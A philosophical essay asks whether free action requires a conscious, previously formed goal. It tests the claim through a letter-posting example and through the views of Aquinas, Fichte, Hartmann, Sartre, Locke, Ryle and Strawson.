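# Whether free agency requires consciousness of a goal

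## What does the claim say?

The claim is that people act freely only when they have settled on a goal, are conscious of it, and act because of it. A free agent is a being whose acts are, at least sometimes, up to that being. A sneeze is not up to the person who sneezes, and most people would say the same of a sleepwalker's trip to the refrigerator. Thinkers from Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century to the present have defended versions of the claim. Opponents reply that people do many things freely, such as greeting a neighbour or changing gear, with no such goal in mind.

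The claim has four parts. An aim is a state of affairs for whose sake the agent acts. The agent must represent this aim as something to bring about (the representation condition), form it before acting (the priority condition), be conscious of it (the consciousness condition), and act because of it (the causal condition). Recent writers often state several of these conditions as one. The philosopher Alfred Mele, for example, sets out and then criticises an argument against free will with the premise that no bodily act is free unless a conscious decision or conscious intention helped to cause it.

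The claim is that free action requires all four conditions, but meeting them may not be enough. A clerk whom a robber forces to open a safe has an aim, forms it before acting, is vividly conscious of it and acts because of it, but does not open the safe freely. Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues refuse to equate free will with conscious decision-making for this reason in *Free will without consciousness?* (2022).

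### The letter

At breakfast Ruth decides to post a letter to her sister on the way home from work. After work she walks to the postbox and drops the letter in. All four conditions hold, and almost everyone would agree that she acted freely. Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose first that the letter has stuck to the back of a parcel, and Ruth posts the parcel. She has posted the letter too, but only in the sense that someone who turns on a light may unknowingly alert a burglar, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*. She did not represent the letter's being in the post as something to bring about. The other three conditions fail too, since she had no aim to form early, be conscious of or act on. The words "as something to bring about" matter because if Ruth had merely expected her husband to post the letter, she would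 have represented the same state of affairs, but as a prediction. A goal representation, the inner state that stands for an aim and can guide behaviour towards it, may also be unconscious, so Ruth could meet the representation condition without meeting the consciousness condition. Some philosophers think that simple agency needs no representation at all. Barandiaran and colleagues, discussed in the same entry, count bacteria as minimal agents because bacteria regulate their own exchanges with their surroundings.

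Ruth could also act without having the aim beforehand. In this case, she has given the letter no thought all day, but she comes round the corner, sees the postbox, and posts the letter, forming the aim as she moves. She still acts intentionally, but without a prior plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) has a similar case, in which a person waves an arm intentionally without planning to.

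How long before the act the aim must exist depends on which kind of intention priority requires. Mele et al. (2021) distinguish distal intentions, which are about doing something later, from proximal intentions, which are about what to do now. Someone who intends to go to the pub tomorrow has a distal intention. Someone who intends to leave the office for the pub right now has a proximal one, and so does someone who has thought of stopping a film but intends to carry on watching. Ruth's decision at breakfast gave her a distal intention, and at the postbox she had a proximal one. (Volition is an older word for, roughly, a proximal intention that is starting and guiding an act.) If priority requires a distal intention, Ruth's impulsive posting doesn't meet the requirement. If a proximal intention formed an instant before her hand moves is enough, it may. *Beyond Button Presses*, a paper on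 the neuroscience of free action, says that for the acts philosophers usually have in mind, a conscious decision of either kind is enough, and perhaps even an intention that the agent acquired without deciding.

Some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. If so, Ruth is, in a stretched sense, posting her letter from breakfast onwards, and "before the act" loses its plain meaning. Most philosophers of action instead treat an intention for the future as a separate mental state. Donald Davidson came round to this view by considering pure intending, in which the agent has taken no step towards acting. For example, a reviewer can intend to write a review before opening the book.

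It is harder to describe a case that lacks only consciousness of the goal. Imagine that at breakfast Ruth half hears a remark about the six o'clock collection and, without noticing, forms the aim of posting the letter. The aim leads her to take the longer street home, and her hand posts the letter while she talks on the phone. At no point could she have said what she was trying to do. Whether people ever pursue aims this way is a question for experiment, and the example only shows what the condition rules out. Woodward begins *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action* with a similar case, in which a sleepwalker breaks the family diet by eating cake at night. The eating does not seem free, and the sleepwalker's lack of awareness seems to explain why.

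Philosophers distinguish two senses of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when Ruth thinks with a small jolt, "the letter!" A state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. During an afternoon meeting Ruth feels nothing about the letter, but she declines a colleague's offer of a lift because it would miss the postbox. Her aim is available to her reasoning even though she isn't dwelling on it. Woodward writes mainly about phenomenal consciousness but thinks the two kinds overlap enough for most purposes, partly because experimenters generally test for both by asking people what they are aware of. Mudrik and colleagues write almost entirely about access consciousness.

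Mudrik and colleagues also distinguish between the things a person might be conscious of when deciding. Ruth might be conscious of what influenced her (the letter lay next to her keys), of what she decided, of how the one led to the other, or of the deciding itself. The consciousness condition concerns her aim, which falls under what she decided, so she can meet it without knowing that the keys had any effect. They think it is too much to require awareness of every influence, because the influences on a decision include all the earlier causes behind the immediate ones.

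Finally, causation may be missing. Ruth decides at breakfast to post a letter and still has it in mind as she stands by the box, when a passer-by knocks her elbow and the letter falls through the slot. She has what she wanted, but she did not post the letter. Nor is just any kind of causation enough. If her resolve makes her so nervous that her fingers open over the slot, her aim has caused the letter to drop, but she still has not acted. In Davidson's original example, a climber's intention to drop the man on his rope unnerves him into loosening his grip. Philosophers call such sequences deviant causal chains, and they have found it very hard to say in general what the right kind of causing is. A minority deny that acting for an aim is a matter of causes inside the agent. They can accept that Ruth must act because of her aim, but they explain "because" differently.

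### Three strengths of the claim

The conditions so far apply to a single act. The claim is stronger the more closely it requires each free act to be tied to a conscious aim, and a small change to the example distinguishes the stronger and weaker versions. Ruth again decides at breakfast to post the letter. That evening, while absorbed in a phone call, she turns off the main road, takes out the letter and posts it without thinking about it.

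On the strict version, an act is free only if the agent consciously formed an aim for that particular act beforehand. Ruth formed no such aim for turning off the road or reaching into her bag, so neither act counts as free. Whether the posting meets the requirement depends on how a defender of the strict version interprets her decision at breakfast. If it was already a decision about this very act, the posting meets the requirement. If it was only a plan that left the moment and the movements open, Ruth needed a new conscious aim when she reached the box, and she did not have one.

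Under the inherited version, more acts can be free, because an act can be free if it carries out an aim that the agent consciously formed earlier. The turning, the reaching and the posting can therefore all be free because of the aim formed at breakfast.

If Ruth made no decision at breakfast either, there is no earlier conscious aim for the act to inherit. The letter has been in her coat for a week, and she posts it in mid-conversation without ever having been conscious of an aim to do so. She may still have acted freely on the capacity version, which requires a free agent to be able to form aims and be conscious of them, but not to do so for each free act. Ruth could have stopped, looked at the address and thought again. "Able" needs careful definition here, because a sleepwalker also has this ability in general but lacks it while sleepwalking.

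Woodward makes similar distinctions between kinds of control. Control is direct when the agent consciously generates the act, and indirect when the act comes from a habit or standing intention that the agent consciously set up. It is counterfactual when the agent would have generated the act if automatic processes had not been enough. He compares counterfactual control to a project manager whose team is so good that she never intervenes, although she would if it went off track. He accepts the implication that an agent could act freely even if conscious states never caused anything the agent did. These distinctions matter most for habit, which is the obvious difficulty for the strict version of the claim.

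### What the claim is not about

Free action has several close relatives, and evidence about one of them often passes for evidence about another.

The concept closest to free action is intentional action, which on the view that Anscombe and Davidson made standard is, roughly, action for a reason. The two are distinct, because the clerk at the safe acts intentionally but not freely. If every free act is intentional, free action requires whatever intentional action requires. But free action may have further requirements, so a proof that people can act intentionally without being conscious of their aims would leave open whether they can act *freely* in that condition. Some philosophers, including Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor, reject the assumption that every free act is intentional. They hold that an agent can begin an act for no reason and with no prior intention.

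Most theorists take free will to be the ability to act freely, according to a review of free will research from the John Templeton Foundation (2020). People can have an ability without using it, so even many unfree acts in a laboratory need not show that a person lacks free will. Some philosophers add that free will requires more than the ability to do what one chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* (2002) gives the example of Luke, an agoraphobic who would go outside if he chose to, but whose fear makes him unable to choose to.

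Moral responsibility is also distinct from free agency, although some philosophers define free will as whatever control responsibility requires. In the sense most common in this debate, people are responsible for an act if they deserve blame for it when it is wrong, or praise when it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of them. Ruth posts her letter freely but deserves neither blame nor praise. If she had promised to post it and forgotten, her sister might fairly blame her, even though forgetting is not a free act and has no aim. Responsibility may also require consciousness of something other than the aim. Neil Levy, whose view Woodward discusses, holds that people are responsible only if they are conscious of the facts that make their act good or bad. If Ruth's husband slipped a slander into the envelope without her knowledge, she is conscious of her aim but not of the fact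 that makes posting the letter bad, so she does not meet Levy's condition.

The claim is also neutral on determinism, the thesis that every event has causes that together guarantee it. Compatibilists think that free action could exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists deny it. Whether or not earlier events guaranteed Ruth's decision at breakfast, she formed an aim, was conscious of it and acted because of it. The causal condition does not imply determinism, since a cause can raise the probability of an act without guaranteeing it. An incompatibilist will want to add a condition that the future is open, but either side can accept or reject the four conditions. Woodward calls the two questions largely independent. "Largely" allows for theories such as Henry Stapp's, on which conscious states help to settle what physics leaves undetermined, but these have few adherents.

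### Necessary, or merely usual in human beings

"Free action requires consciousness" can mean that free action is impossible without consciousness, in any creature or machine. It can also mean that humans, as they happen to be built, rely on consciousness when they act freely. Similarly, birds need feathers to fly, but flight itself doesn't require feathers, since bats fly without them. Woodward makes the same kind of point about planning, learning complex new behaviour and the other functions that psychologists assign to consciousness. Humans may have evolved to use consciousness for these functions without it being necessary for them.

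The two theses need different evidence. Studies of human subjects can establish that people need to be conscious of an aim to plan an errand or resist a temptation, which would support dependence in human beings. Showing necessity in principle also requires an argument about what freedom is, one that would hold equally for agents with a different history and construction. Artificial agents are therefore a natural test case. Human evidence can still refute necessity, because a single person who acted freely without meeting the conditions of the strict version, for example, would refute that version.

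## Why would control over an act require knowing its end?

Thomas Aquinas argued that people control an act only if they do it for an end that their reason has grasped. Because the argument is about what control is, it applies to any agent, not only human beings, if it succeeds. "End" is his word for an aim, and he uses it both for the thing someone is after, such as the money a greedy man wants, and for having that thing. The second use is closer to "aim" because having the money is a state of affairs. He built the argument on Aristotle's account of voluntary action, which requires much less.

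### Aristotle on voluntary action

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an act is voluntary if it starts in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not move voluntarily, because his movement starts outside him. Someone who only means to show how a catapult works, but sets it off, does not fire it voluntarily, because he did not know what he was doing. People can also be wrong about what an act will lead to, as when someone gives a man a drink to save his life and it kills him.

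Children and other animals pass this test, and so do adults who act in anger or on the spur of the moment. But these acts lack choice, which for Aristotle is a desire, reached by deliberation, for something in one's own power. So when Ruth sees the postbox and posts her letter on impulse, she acts voluntarily but does not choose to. Aristotle also saw that people don't deliberate where they have no doubt, as when someone who can write forms the letters of the alphabet.

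Aquinas agreed that animals act voluntarily, but he denied that they control what they do. In his argument, he tried to explain what they lack.

### The argument in steps

The argument is spread over two chapters, or "questions", of his *Summa Theologiae*. One is *Man's Ultimate End*, which opens the part on human action, and the other is the sixth question of the same part, New Advent's *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*. In each, Aquinas lists objections to his view, gives his own answer and then replies to the objections. Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

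1. Human acts, in the proper sense, are those that belong to people as people. What sets people apart from other animals is that they are masters of their acts. So human acts are the acts of which people are masters.
2. People are masters of their acts through reason and will.
3. So a human act comes from a deliberate act of will.
4. Whatever a power of the mind brings about depends on that power's object, the kind of thing it is directed at. Sight has colour as its object, and the will has the end, or the good.
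5. So every human act is for an end.
6. An agent directs itself to an end only if it has some knowledge of that end. Otherwise something else has directed it there.
7. An agent can deliberate, and so either go after the end or not, only if it knows the end as an end and knows how the means relate to it.
8. So to be master of an act, an agent must know the act's end in this fuller way.

Aquinas calls everything else that people do "acts of a man", as opposed to "human acts". De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, includes reflexes, pains and the sudden return of a memory among acts of a man. These acts happen in or through a person, but the person does not control them.

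The claim that the will's object is the end follows from Aquinas's account of the will as rational appetite, an inclination towards what reason presents as good. On this view, willing with no end would be like seeing without seeing anything. Philosophers such as Ginet and O'Connor, who think an agent can begin an act for no reason, would have to reject this account of the will.

Aquinas also considers an objection to the idea that people act because of an end. Causes come before their effects, but the end comes last. Ruth's sister gets the letter days after Ruth posts it, so how can her getting it explain the posting? Aquinas replies that the end is last in execution but first in intention. He later describes these as two orders, each of which needs a starting point. The order of intention starts with the end, because without it nothing would move Ruth to act. The order of execution starts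 with the first of the means, which for Ruth is picking up a pen. Without a first means, she would deliberate forever and never begin.

Her sister's having the letter therefore explains why Ruth posted it, because Ruth intended her sister to have it. This gives Aquinas the representation and causal conditions, but not yet the priority condition, because "first in intention" means first in the explanation of the act. An intention could come first in that sense and still begin at the same moment as the movement it explains.

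### The arrow and the dog

An arrow flies towards a target because an archer aimed it. Aquinas thinks that everything in nature tends towards some end, since a thing with no tendency to one effect in particular would not do this rather than that. What varies is where the direction comes from. An arrow has no awareness of the target. An animal does apprehend what it is after, but Aquinas still compares it to the arrow, because it follows an inclination that nature, and ultimately God, gave it. Only a being with reason directs itself. (The same comparison lies behind a common doubt about machines whose goals other people supply.)

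People can resemble the arrow too. Aquinas says that someone who acts on another's command need not know the end. If Ruth's manager hands her a sealed envelope and tells her to post it, she may not know what it is for, but she does know one end, which is to get the envelope into the box. Aquinas allows for this elsewhere when he says that an act has one nearest end and may have many remoter ones. The argument is most plausible if mastery of an act requires knowing only its nearest end, since otherwise few employees would be masters of what they do at work.

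Aquinas calls an animal's knowledge of its end imperfect. The animal apprehends the thing that is in fact its end, and no more. Simpson (2001), in *Thomas Aquinas' concept of freedom*, gives the example of a dog digging up a bone. The dog is after the bone, but it does not recognise the bone as an end or think of digging as a means. Perfect knowledge includes both thoughts.

Knowing a means as a means and an end as an end matters when Ruth hesitates at her front door because it is raining. She knows that posting the letter is a means, so she can compare it with telephoning. She also knows that her sister's hearing the news is the end, so she can ask whether it is worth getting wet for, or whether it matters today. Either thought could lead her to stay at home. The dog digging for its bone can have neither. It may stop if its owner shouts, but only because fear has outweighed appetite, not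 because it has considered whether the bone is worth the trouble. Aquinas writes that an agent with imperfect knowledge "is moved to the end at once".

Simpson draws the rest of the explanation from Aquinas's wider theory. The will has a fixed inclination only to the good in general. Any particular thing is good in some respects and lacking in others, so reason can find grounds for and against it, and can reconsider its own verdict. No particular end therefore compels the will. Aquinas makes mastery depend on this openness to opposites, and he reserves praise and blame for acts that have it.

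Since Aquinas's own time, many readers have thought that on his theory people's judgements about what to do cause their choices, and that people do not control those judgements. In that case, knowing an end as an end would only mean that judgement, rather than appetite, determines what a person does. Hoffmann and Michon argue in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* (2017) that Aquinas rejected this kind of determinism and thought moral responsibility presupposes the ability to do otherwise. But even a compatibilist who thinks that judgement determines choice can accept most of the argument, because Ruth's staying at home would still depend on her comparing ends, which the dog cannot do.

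Aristotle says that people deliberate about means and never about ends. A doctor, for example, does not ask whether to heal, only how. Aquinas speaks of deliberating about the end as well. They disagree less than they may seem to, because an end in one piece of reasoning can be a means in another. A doctor who practises medicine to support a family can ask whether to go on healing people at all. Aquinas excludes only the ultimate end, happiness, from this kind of comparison.

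A more serious problem is that Aquinas underrates animals. De Haan points out that Aquinas's stock example, a sheep running from a wolf, describes a reaction and leaves out what the wolf is doing. Wolves pick out suitable prey, try to surprise it and coordinate with the rest of the pack. Clark's nutcrackers, birds of the crow family, hide more than 30,000 pine seeds a year and recover them over six months. "At once" describes such behavior poorly. De Haan would say instead that an animal's nature directs it to a limited range of goods, though he still holds that no species except humans understands its ends as ends.

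If De Haan is right, masters of their acts must differ from other agents in understanding an end as an end, rather than in patience or flexibility. Such understanding is much harder to establish by watching what an animal does.

### The beard and the traveller

Aquinas considers the objection that people seem to do some things for no end, as when a man strokes his beard without deliberating, while thinking about something else. He replies that an act like this is not properly a human act, because it does not come from the deliberation of reason. It has an "imagined end" of a sort, but not one that reason set in advance.

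The reply keeps the rule that every human act is for an end by denying that stroking a beard is a human act. On the strict version of the claim, if Aquinas means that each human act needs its own deliberation, greeting a neighbour and changing gear would not be human acts either, since they need no more deliberation than stroking a beard. Yet most people think they do these things freely.

His other reply suggests a different answer. Aquinas holds that people want everything they want for the sake of their ultimate end, and the objection is that they hardly ever think about it. He answers that they need not, because the force of the first intention stays in every later desire, just as a traveller need not think of the destination at every step. This illustration works only if the steps are for the sake of arriving even while the traveller's mind is elsewhere. This is the inherited version,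 and Ruth's absent-minded turn off the main road, after her decision at breakfast, is like one of the traveller's steps.

The traveller gives his legs no more attention than the other man gives his hand, but the steps carry out something the traveller decided on, while the strokes carry out no decision. A defender of the strict version could still accept this example by treating the whole journey as one act with one aim and the steps as parts of it. But that defence depends heavily on how one counts acts, and Aquinas gives no rule for counting them here. The example also doesn't help with acts that come from long practice rather than any particular decision, which are the ones that modern accounts of habit try to explain.

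### What mastery requires

Aquinas comes closest to saying how much thought he requires when he asks whether something can be voluntary without any act. His example is a ship that sinks because the helmsman stopped steering. The sinking is the helmsman's doing if he could and should have steered. One objection is that voluntariness requires knowledge, and knowing is itself an act. Aquinas replies in Question 6 that knowledge is necessary only so that it is "in one's power to consider, to wish and to act". Even failing to consider something can therefore be voluntary.

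This is effectively the capacity version. It also limits "able" to what the agent could do at the time, as that version needed, because a helmsman who could not steer then is not to blame for the wreck. This limit also rules out the sleepwalker. However, Aquinas's view is harsh on people who forget. If Ruth had promised to post the letter and forgot, Aquinas would count her not thinking of it as voluntary, as long as she could and should have thought of it.

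The helmsman is a case of not acting, and Aquinas does not say in that passage that the same holds for things people do. His wording elsewhere doesn't settle the question. In the English translation, people are masters of their acts because of their "being able to deliberate about them", which would favour the capacity version. But in the Latin, printed beside the translation in an online text of Aquinas's *The Summa Theologica* (1947), a person has deliberation about his acts (*habet deliberationem*), which could mean either the ability to deliberate or the use of it.

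The structure of Aquinas's argument is a better guide than its wording. He explains mastery over one's acts by comparing two kinds of agent, people and animals. A dog digging for a bone cannot weigh the bone against anything else, so none of its digging is under its control in his sense. It follows that a master of its acts must have the power to weigh ends, but not that it must use that power every time it acts. To reach the strict version, Aquinas would need the further premise that an act is under someone's control only if the person exercises that control on the act itself.

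That premise, though some people will find it obvious, overlooks what would have happened if things had been different. Even if Ruth's power to compare ends played no part in her absent-minded turn off the main road, she would have turned back had she remembered halfway that the letter was still at home. A blink would have gone ahead whatever she remembered, so the turn was her doing in a way that a blink is not. Woodward's project manager, who never has to intervene, controls her team in the same way. The argument from mastery therefore supports the capacity version, and the traveller example adds a reason to accept the inherited version where there was an earlier decision. Neither gives much support to the strict version.

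The argument also does not show that the agent must be conscious of the end in every sense. Aquinas writes about knowledge, and people know many things they are not thinking about. To compare two ends, Ruth must have both available to her reasoning, which is roughly access consciousness. None of the eight steps requires there to be something it is like for her to have them available.

Simpson takes unthinking acts, such as a man stroking his beard, to be not voluntary at all. Yet an imagined end sounds very like imperfect knowledge of an end, and in that case stroking a beard would be voluntary in the lesser way that a child's or a dog's acts are. That would still not make it free to a lesser degree. Simpson cites another of Aquinas's works, *De Veritate*, which says that children and animals act of their own accord but without free choice. So in these texts free choice seems to be either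 present or absent, even though voluntariness comes in degrees.

But unlike the dog, the man can ask himself what he gets out of the stroking, and stop, if someone tells him it is distracting. By the standard Aquinas applies to the helmsman, he had the power to consider what his hand was doing, provided he could have noticed it. In that case, the argument gives us reason to say that he used less of his control than Ruth did when she stood at the door and thought about the rain, but no reason to call the stroking unfree.

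Aquinas's treatment of sudden anger makes it still harder to read him as requiring deliberation each time. He regards acts done on a sudden impulse of passion as sins, and so as voluntary. Simpson discusses Eleonore Stump's argument that these agents could not have done otherwise, and that choice is therefore not essential to freedom as Aquinas understands it. Simpson replies that the interplay of reason and will always leaves another choice possible, but admits that the passages are hard to reconcile. Someone who lashes out has not deliberated, yet Aquinas blames him, while also holding that blame belongs only to acts done with perfect knowledge of the end. Perhaps it is enough that the man could have stopped to think. Or perhaps he is at fault for something he did earlier, like Aristotle's drunkard, whose penalty is doubled because he could have avoided getting drunk. On either reading,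 a person can be to blame for an act without having deliberately formed an aim for it.

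## Why would self-determination require an aim formed before the act?

Aquinas put the end first in the order of intention, but this does not require the aim to exist before the act begins. Johann Gottlieb Fichte seems to require this in *The System of Ethics* (1798), where he held that a being can determine itself only if its concept of what it is to become precedes what it becomes. In the twentieth century, Nicolai Hartmann and Jean-Paul Sartre also explained action by an end that the agent has in view but has not yet reached.

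The view that self-determination requires an aim formed before the act faces a regress problem. Forming an aim seems to be something people do, often freely. If every free act needs an aim formed beforehand, then freely forming that aim needs an earlier aim, and so on without end.

### Fichte's concept of an end

Fichte begins from a contrast between knowing, where ideas have to follow things, and acting, where things have to follow ideas. When Ruth looks to see whether the postbox is full, her idea of the box has to match the box, but when she posts her letter, the letter's position has to match her idea of where it should be. Fichte calls the idea that guides action the concept of an end (*Zweckbegriff*). He complains that philosophers had only asked how ideas come to agree with things, and that nobody had asked how things come to agree with ideas because people affect the world all day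 and find it natural.

In the first part of the book, which A. E. Kroeger translated as *The Science of Ethics as Based on the Science of Knowledge* (1907), he says that to will something is to think of it as merely possible and to demand that it become actual. If Ruth thought the letter was already in the box, she would be perceiving something rather than willing it. This is very nearly the representation condition. It also implies some priority, since the aim must exist while the thing aimed at does not. But this only requires the aim to come before the result, not before the act. If Ruth forms her aim as her hand starts to move, she still forms it before the letter lands in the box.

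Fichte's argument for a stronger kind of priority starts from a steel spring. With the steps numbered, it goes like this:

1. A compressed spring pushes back. The push comes from the spring itself and not from the hand that presses it, yet nobody would call the spring free.
2. The trouble is not just that the spring has to push back. Suppose it sometimes pushed back and sometimes gave way, for no reason anyone could find. That would be blind chance, and nobody would call it freedom either.
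3. What the spring lacks is self-determination. Its nature settles what it does under pressure, and it did not settle its own nature, because it did not exist before it had one.
4. So whatever determines itself must in some sense exist before it has a determinate character.
5. No mere thing can do this, since a thing and its nature arrive together.
6. An intelligence can. It can have a concept of what it is to be before it is that, and it can become that because of the concept.
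7. So only an intelligence can be free.

(A reader who looks up step 4 in Kroeger's version will find that something which determines itself "is to be called force". The German original, *Das System der Sittenlehre nach den Principien der Wissenschaftslehre*, has *frei*, "free".)

Nothing in Ruth's situation at breakfast makes her someone who posts a letter that day. She first thinks of herself as posting it, and becomes someone who does because she had that thought. The spring never has a thought about what it will do, so its behaviour can follow only from what it already is.

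Fichte believed this also improved on Kant, who had defined freedom as the power to begin a state absolutely. Fichte thought the definition excellent but unhelpful, because Kant did not explain how anything could begin absolutely. On Fichte's account, the new state comes from thinking, not from nothing or from an earlier state of the world. Allen Wood, in *Fichte's Deduction of the Moral Principle*, reads this as an answer to William James's dilemma that a choice is unfree whether or not something causes it. On Wood's reading, a self-determined act is grounded in a standard that the agent sets in acting, so it is neither caused from outside nor accidental.

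The argument depends most on step 6, which a determinist will not grant. Ruth's thought at breakfast was also an event with a history. She saw the letter next to her keys, she is fond of her sister, and she slept well. A determinist will ask why the thought shouldn't follow from these as the spring's push follows from the steel. Fichte answers that thinking is pure activity and has no fixed nature from which anything could follow. But he says he cannot demonstrate this to anyone, and that each reader must find it by attending to their own thinking. He also admits that theory cannot refute someone who insists that willing has an outside cause nobody can comprehend. He resolves to regard himself as independent, and he calls the resolve a faith.

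For readers who do not share the faith, the argument supports a weaker but still useful conclusion. Unlike what the spring does, what Ruth does depends on a thought about something that is not yet the case. A compatibilist can accept that difference and add that the thought had causes.

Even for readers who do share it, the argument may not show that the aim must form earlier in time. In the modern translation that Wood quotes, Fichte writes that "the concept of a certain being precedes this being". Although "precedes" sounds temporal, Wood argues that it must mean that what the self becomes depends on its concept, because there may never be a time at which the free self exists without having already determined itself. If Wood is right, Fichte's position is close to Aquinas's, in that the act must depend on the aim. Ruth's impulsive posting meets that condition, even though its aim and movement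 begin together.

### Planning backwards

Nicolai Hartmann gives a better reason to think that the aim must come earlier in time. In *Teleologisches Denken* (1951), as Scanziani explains in *Das teleologische Denken bei Nicolai Hartmann* (2019), he divides purposive action into three stages. An agent sets an end, works backwards from it to choose the means, and then carries out those means in order.

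Suppose Ruth wants her sister to have a letter by Saturday. Ruth can imagine it arriving before she sends it. Hartmann says that in setting an end, consciousness leaps over the flow of time and makes something future present to itself. Ruth then works backward. For the letter to arrive on Saturday, it has to be in the mailbox by six on Friday, so she has to pass the mailbox on her way home, so the letter has to be in her bag when she leaves the house. She can put it in her bag now, so she stops working backward and does it. The steps then happen in the usual order, each causing the next.

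Hartmann insists that the forward stage is an ordinary causal process. He rejects the idea that a future state pulls events towards it, since what does not exist yet cannot do anything. Purpose does not need gaps in causation either. Ruth can choose means only because she knows what they will bring about, and if letters went astray at random she could not plan. Fichte, by contrast, thought that freedom could not arise within an unbroken series of states each following from the last. Hartmann holds that causes leave room for a further kind of determination on top of them, which planning supplies.

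He also points out that nobody can tell from a series of causes alone whether it is a series of means. An envelope could go into a bag, the bag could go past a postbox, and the envelope could go into the slot, all without anyone planning it. On his view, setting the end and choosing the means beforehand is what makes such a series purposive.

This argument does support priority, because the stages must happen in order. An agent needs an end before choosing means to it, and must choose the means before carrying them out. But the argument applies only to acts for which the agent has to find means. When Ruth turns a corner, sees the box and posts the letter, she has nothing to work out, and the two earlier stages take only an instant or don't happen at all. The argument also doesn't require a new aim for each step, since walking past the box on Friday is part of a plan she already has. Hartmann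 therefore supports the inherited version for planned acts, but gives no reason to extend the priority condition to all free acts.

Hartmann also concludes that means cannot be chosen backwards from an end unless a consciousness comes first. He used this against people who find purposes in nature. He denies that there is a purpose where no consciousness has set an end and selected the means, even though living things look so purposive that an observer is almost forced to think of them that way. His stages alone do not establish that consciousness is required. Working backwards requires something that represents the end before the means are available, but a route-planning program can search backwards from the destination without anyone supposing it is conscious. Hartmann also needs the premise that only a consciousness can make the future present to itself in the way he describes.

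Rudolf Steiner also made consciousness central to freedom. In *Conscious Human Action*, the opening chapter of *The Philosophy of Freedom* (1894), he objects that determinists put a diplomat's negotiations in the same class as a child's craving for milk and ignore the "profound difference between knowing and not knowing why I act". He requires agents to know their motives, whenever those motives arise.

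### Sartre's careless smoker

Part IV of Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943) opens with the complaint that philosophers argue about free will without first asking what an action is. Sartre answers that an action is by nature intentional. A careless smoker who blows up a powder magazine has not acted, but a worker who dynamites a quarry on instructions has, because he knew what he was doing and was carrying out a conscious project. The agent need not foresee every consequence. The emperor Constantine did not know that moving his residence to Byzantium would help split the Christian Church, but he did act, since he meant to create a new imperial city and created one.

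Sartre's reason for requiring a project is close to Fichte's. He argues that no existing state of affairs can by itself move anyone to act, because to act is to aim at something that does not exist. He imagines a worker in 1830 whose life is miserable but who cannot conceive of a society without that misery, and so puts up with it as part of the order of things. The worker finds his society unbearable, and has a motive for revolt, only once he can picture a different one.

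This supports the representation condition and some form of the consciousness condition, but not priority. Sartre thinks that people's projects are normally in what they do, rather than settled on beforehand. People are conscious of their projects without reflecting on them, as someone counting coins is conscious of counting without thinking "I am counting". He says that by the time people weigh up their reasons, they have already decided what will count as a reason and how much. If Ruth stands at her front door wondering whether the news is worth getting wet for, her concern for her sister has already made the news count as a reason to go.

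Wood credits Fichte with the idea behind Sartre's slogan that existence precedes essence, since Fichte's free self also has to exist before it has a nature. But Wood thinks the two disagree about what guides the self. For Fichte, self-determination needs an objective standard, ultimately the moral law, and a choice made without any ground would not be an act of will. Sartre recognises no such standard, which affects what each can say about where free action starts.

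### The regress

Suppose that every free act needs an aim formed beforehand, and that forming such an aim is also a free act. If Ruth posts a letter freely, she must already have formed the aim of posting it. To form that aim freely, she needed an earlier one, something like the aim of coming to aim at posting the letter, and another before that, without end. Nobody believes that Ruth formed infinitely many aims, even though they could all fit into a finite time if each took half as long to form as the next. So if the premises hold, she did not post the letter freely, and nobody has ever done anything freely.

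The regress objection assumes that an aim must be formed before the act, that forming it is also an act, and that this earlier act must be free if the later one is to be free. On the strict version of the claim, the regress arises for every free act. On the inherited version it arises less often, but it still arises because the aim that later acts inherit must first have been formed. On the capacity version it never starts, because people can have the ability to form aims before they use it.

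John Locke, Gilbert Ryle and Galen Strawson all gave arguments of this kind, and they used them to reach quite different conclusions.

In the chapter on power in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (II.xxi), Locke defines freedom as the power to do something or not do it, according to what one's mind prefers. He describes a man who wakes in a room with someone he has longed to see, not knowing that the door is locked. The man stays willingly, but he is not free, because he could not leave if he preferred to. Locke thinks that asking whether a man is also free to *will* whichever he pleases amounts to asking whether he can will what he wills. Anyone who takes that question seriously has to suppose one will that determines the acts of another, a further will that determines the first, and so on to infinity. Locke therefore concludes that freedom applies to actions and not to the will.

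Locke therefore uses the regress to protect freedom of action. Ruth posts the letter freely if she would post it if she preferred to and keep it if she preferred that, and no one needs to ask whether her preference was free. Locke was not fully satisfied with this account. Later in the chapter he says that people can suspend a desire while they examine it, and he calls this power the source of all liberty. But suspending a desire is also something people do, so one can ask whether they do it freely, just as one can ask the question Locke wanted to avoid, whether they will freely.

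Ryle had a different target in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the theory that a bodily movement is voluntary when an inner act of will, a volition, causes it. He asks whether volitions are themselves voluntary. If a man cannot help willing to pull the trigger, it is absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If his volition is voluntary, then by the theory it must come from an earlier volition, that one from another, and so on. Ryle concludes that volitions are a myth. He accepts that people act voluntarily, but denies that an event in the mind just before an act makes it voluntary.

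Ryle threatens the causal condition more than Locke does, since Locke accepted that preferences produce actions. But Ryle's argument works only against someone who defines the voluntary as what volitions cause. A philosopher who believes in volitions but explains "voluntary" differently, for instance by what the agent could have been persuaded to do instead, can call a volition voluntary without positing another volition as its cause.

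Strawson's version, in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), doesn't rely on acts of will. People do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter. That would require them to have chosen, consciously and for reasons, to be that way. But choosing for reasons requires principles of choice, by which Strawson means preferences, values and ideals. They would have to have chosen those principles too, in the light of earlier ones, and this series of choices can't go back forever. Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true.

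Strawson would ask why Ruth cares about her sister, not how she formed the aim of posting the letter. If she never chose to care, then on his view she is not ultimately responsible for posting it, even if she needed no earlier aim to form this one. But the four conditions never required her to have made herself. People who reject ultimate responsibility can still distinguish what Ruth does at the postbox from what happens when a passer-by knocks her elbow, and the claim that free action needs an aim is about that distinction.

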